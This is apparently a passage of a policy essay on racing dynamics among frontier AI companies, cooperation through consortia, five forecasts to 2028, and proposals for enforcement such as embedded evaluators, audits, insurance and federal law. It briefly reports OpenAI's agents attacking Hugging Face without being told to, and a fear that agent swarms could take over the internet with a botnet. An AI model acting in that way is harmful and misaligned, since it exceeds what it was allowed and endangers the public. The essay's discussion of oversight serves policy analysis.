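More teams also raise the danger, because the best two are likely to be closer in skill. If skill is spread evenly over a fixed range, the expected gap between the top two is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed.

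Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows its rival is close behind cuts its safety level, whereas a team that doesn't know may be more careful. But the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to what a rival does, so the model leaves out most of what a consortium is for.

### A race that companies can slow

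*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can at any time change how fast they develop AI, from a full stop to a maximum speed. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, slower than that maximum. While the more advanced company's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

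The result depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety. When the danger is low, both companies race. When it is high, racing by both is no longer stable, because the leader does better by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. In between, each company does what it expects the other to do, so it is stable for both to race or for both to hold back. Across most of this middle range, both companies would prefer that they both hold back, but neither can bring that about alone.

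In the middle range, a consortium could help without punishing anyone if it gave each company reason to believe that the other was holding back. The gain from racing can also be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced too. A modest fine or a large customer's preference might then be enough to make the leader slow down.

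Pacing is harder when companies hide their models. If each company sees its rival's progress only after a delay, a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula with the profit, discount and safety figures from that example, but assumes a constant level of danger whenever a company is ahead of safety.

| Danger (hazard rate) | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
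|---|---|
| 0.4 | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Pacing can last at any delay |

The time units don't correspond to months or years, so only the relative lengths of the delays are informative. If the danger rises by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, pacing can continue despite a delay about seven times as long. If the companies think the danger is moderate, they need to see each other's internal models almost immediately.

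This result is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases danger, because the two concern different kinds of information. Knowing how close a rival is encourages a company to neglect safety, while knowing whether the rival has kept its safety commitments lets the company cooperate safely. A consortium should therefore have an independent evaluator confirm that members are complying, without telling them how capable one another's models are. That would also reduce the antitrust risk.

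Fudenberg and Koh's model has limits too. It has only two companies, and they can't speed up safety research by spending more on it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of an AI race, makes both assumptions and lists them as limitations. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model also care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. If they cared about other people's losses, they would hold back more readily. But an accident that harmed the public and left the companies in business would deter them less than the model implies. Pacing also has to start early. If safety has already fallen far behind, the companies race anyway because they would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up.

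Experiments provide a rough check on how people behave in such races. In a game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) takes from Domingos and Han, two players each choose safe or unsafe development in every round. Safe development costs money and moves a player forward 1 step. Unsafe development moves a player forward 1.5 steps but adds to the risk of a setback if that player wins. A player who is two steps behind a safe rival can therefore catch up in four unsafe rounds, if the race lasts that long, but the players don't know how many rounds there will be.

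*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants responded to their opponent's previous choice and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. The participants were not chief executives and had little to lose, but the result suggests that the companies in third or fourth place need the closest watching, while most public attention goes to the leader.

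### Why companies might cooperate anyway

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield made the best-known case that AI companies can cooperate on safety despite competition, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They accepted that competition can lead every company to invest less in safety than it would like. But they argued that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another to do so, gain more from cooperating together, lose less if they cooperate alone, gain less by cheating, and face a worse outcome if they all race. Companies and governments can change each of these conditions.

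Some conditions in frontier AI already favour cooperation. There are few leading companies, so each can follow the others closely, and one company's restraint makes a visible difference. By contrast, GIFCT has 44 members, most of which have never had much influence over X. But members of a small group are harder to replace. The Frontier Model Forum would lose a sixth of its membership if it expelled one company.

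The companies also share some of the risk, because a catastrophe caused by one company's model could bring severe restrictions on all of them. Shared risk of this kind helped INPO get inspectors into its members' control rooms, but it isn't enough by itself, since the chemical industry faced it too and produced a much weaker programme.

Employees of AI companies have unusual influence because their skills are scarce. Amodei describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had persuaded them. He writes that after a few did, the other companies nearly always became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

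Companies weakened their pledges to pause while they were competing for the same researchers, which is a reason to doubt that there is a race to the top. Such a race may explain why they copied one another's safety frameworks, which are easy to publish, but it didn't protect the promises that were hardest to keep. Recruitment probably rewards practices that candidates can see and that don't slow the work down much.

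The optimists' best argument is that the EU and California already have powers over frontier companies that no government had over GIFCT's members in 2017. A company that expects regulation may also want to shape it by behaving well now. That incentive weakens if the government announces that it doesn't intend to regulate.

### Whether social media bodies are a fair comparison

A critic could say that GIFCT, GNI and DTSP reveal little about AI. Terrorist videos do harm every day, and a platform can remove one tomorrow that it missed today, but an AI catastrophe might happen only once. A platform that neglects moderation mainly harms its users and the public, while a reckless AI company might also harm its rivals. AI companies therefore have more reason to police one another than platforms do.

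AI companies, however, may lose more by complying than platforms do. Good moderation is expensive, but a platform that hires more moderators doesn't usually lose its place in the market, while an AI company that delays a release by three months might. If platforms often neglected a standard that posed little threat to their market position, AI companies are probably more likely to neglect one that poses a greater threat to theirs.

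The Global Network Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence & Emerging Technologies* rejects the idea that AI needs entirely new ways of thinking, and GNI has begun to explore its members' AI practices through its existing assessments. These assessments suit questions such as how a company handles a government's demand for a chatbot user's data. They are less helpful for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train, because GNI's assessors review procedures and a few past cases.

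The comparison between other technology consortia and frontier AI groups is most reliable for how boards of competitors behave. Google, Meta and Microsoft have sat on both kinds of body, and a company's lawyers will worry about precedents and lawsuits whether the subject is videos or AI models. The comparison is much less reliable for how strongly a company wants to comply, so the predictions below rely mostly on how groups have treated members after a problem arose.

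### Five predictions

These forecasts cover the period to the end of 2028. The percentages are judgements, because the cases are too few and too unrepresentative to calculate them from.

1. **At least one leading developer will weaken a published safety promise before any AI consortium expels a member for breaking one (90 per cent).** Companies have already revised their frameworks several times, and the Frontier Model Forum has announced no penalty for it. Responsible Care had expelled nobody for poor performance when King and Lenox studied it. An expulsion that came before the next weakening would refute this, and so would a period with neither.

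2. **If a frontier company leaves the Forum or withdraws from a shared commitment, the first to go will do so by its own choice (85 per cent).** X left GIFCT and the EU code this way, and Meta left RE100. Australia's removal of X from its misinformation code is the main counterexample, and it needed independent judges whom the Forum doesn't have. The prediction fails if the first departure is an expulsion.

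3. **The first safety penalty that costs a frontier company at least $10 million will come from outside any consortium (95 per cent).** Philadelphia Electric changed its leadership only after the NRC had closed its reactors, and Symantec sold its certificate business because of the browser makers. A regulator, court, insurer or customer could impose the penalty. A fine or suspension by a consortium that cost a member this much first would prove the prediction wrong.

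4. **The decisive evidence in that case will come from an employee, a victim or an independent researcher, not from a scheduled audit (75 per cent).** Engineers exposed the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom, and a researcher found Symantec's faulty certificates in public logs. Confidence is lower here because evaluators are getting better access, and one of them might find the breach during an agreed review. That would be good news for auditing.

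5. **No leading US developer will delay training its next model by more than 90 days while its main rivals continue, unless a government requires it (70 per cent).** Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial", and Anthropic chose a waiting period much shorter than the one he recommends. But Anthropic has said it may extend its current delay, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. A single voluntary delay of 91 days would refute the prediction and count strongly for the optimists.

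The third prediction is the safest and therefore the least informative. The fifth is the best test of whether competition really prevents costly restraint.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, arguing that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) to deal with emerging risks. By Fudenberg and Koh's count, more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed by September.

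In his September essay, Amodei turned the idea into a three-step plan. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and companies would agree on common standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He gave two reasons for acting now: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

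The administration and its allies in Congress mostly returned responsibility for AI safety to the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and said that making AI safe was a corporate responsibility (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). The president's AI adviser, David Sacks, told Amodei to go ahead and stop pretending he needed permission.

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

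- monitoring of a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the others' reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems

The accord is more specific than many earlier promises, and outsiders can check whether a company has appointed an auditor and a board committee. It also includes Meta and xAI, which have often stayed out of such agreements. But each company's own directors have the final say, and the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no new regulatory requirements. If a company ignores its auditor, the other five signatories have no agreed way to respond, though they could still add one because they promised to meet regularly to set standards.

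Sacks treated the accord as the companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". They disagree about whether the outside backstop is necessary, and the earlier cases support Amodei's view, because none of the voluntary bodies changed a large, unwilling member's conduct without one.

### Proposals for stronger enforcement

**Inspectors inside the companies.** An AI version of INPO would address poor detection, but engineers on loan from competitors would see each other's most valuable secrets. Evaluators from an independent body, embedded in the companies, would avoid this problem. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could notice an omission that an auditor with a list of questions would miss, and they would shorten the delay that makes pacing fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a bank supervisor reports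 to an authority that can punish the bank. An evaluator who can only publish a redacted report is in a position closer to INPO's before the Peach Bottom shutdown. The contract should let evaluators report a serious breach directly to a regulator.

Independent audits are easier to arrange and can cover more companies. GNI's experience suggests that a company shouldn't choose its own auditor or write the first draft of the audit report. Responsible Care showed no average benefit from certification. An audit is most useful if failing it automatically triggers a consequence, such as a notice to customers or a report to the state.

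An insurer that expected to pay for a careless company's accidents could charge the company more or refuse to cover it, and competitors wouldn't have to vote for the penalty. But insurers set prices from past losses, and they have no history of AI catastrophes. The largest disasters would also cost more than any insurer could pay. A company valued at more than a trillion dollars can cover many smaller losses itself, so the law would have to require it to carry insurance, as it does for reactor owners. Even then, the insurer might not use its leverage. Nobody has shown that the nuclear insurer did so at Peach Bottom before the shutdown. Insurance looks more useful for frequent, moderate harms such as cyberattacks by AI agents.

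A company could promise to follow a strict standard once its competitors do. This reduces what a company stands to lose by cooperating alone, which is one of Askell and colleagues' conditions, and it resembles how companies hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry already work roughly this way. But three companies may each wait for the other two. Treaties solve this by taking effect once a set number of countries have ratified them. AI companies could do the same, with an independent evaluator to confirm that the condition has been met. If the standard limits output, they would also need legal protection from antitrust claims.

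**Withholding shared information.** The Frontier Model Forum could make membership more valuable by sharing more information about attacks and flaws, then suspend access for members that break its rules. GIFCT's code for its database offers a model. But an AI company that loses access may not hear about a dangerous flaw and may leave it unfixed, which would harm the public. The Forum should therefore keep sending urgent warnings to everyone and withhold less critical benefits, such as joint research and a vote on standards, although this weakens the penalty.

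In November 2026 Amodei proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and let the government pace development by blocking risky training. The law would provide the outside enforcement that voluntary commitments lack, and because it would bind every US developer, no company would fall behind a domestic rival by complying. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have followed the law.

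Mowshowitz agrees on state law and liability. He objects to the larger strategy because Anthropic is racing to build more powerful AI to lead the race to the top, and he considers even its standards badly inadequate. If he is right, a law based on the best current practice would enforce the wrong standard.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes regulation but questions whether the industry should design it. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Other critics say such rules protect established companies. In October, Sacks attacked a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold he believes much smaller start-ups would eventually cross (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

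How much the proposals protect the leading company depends on their design. Anthropic's own waiting period applies after it trains a model that "advances the frontier". A law with the same trigger would make the leading company wait, but not a start-up that was catching up. Risk assessments and audits, however, cost a small company proportionally more. Congress could limit these requirements to large developers, as California mostly does.

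A speed limit also needs a definition that an inspector can apply. A company might call a new model a minor update, or use it to improve researchers' tools without calling this AI research. The law could require companies to log every internal use of a new model during the waiting period, and embedded evaluators could compare the logs with their computing records.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. Until Congress acts, states and the EU will have to provide most of the backstop, which they can do without waiting for the companies to agree on penalties for one another.
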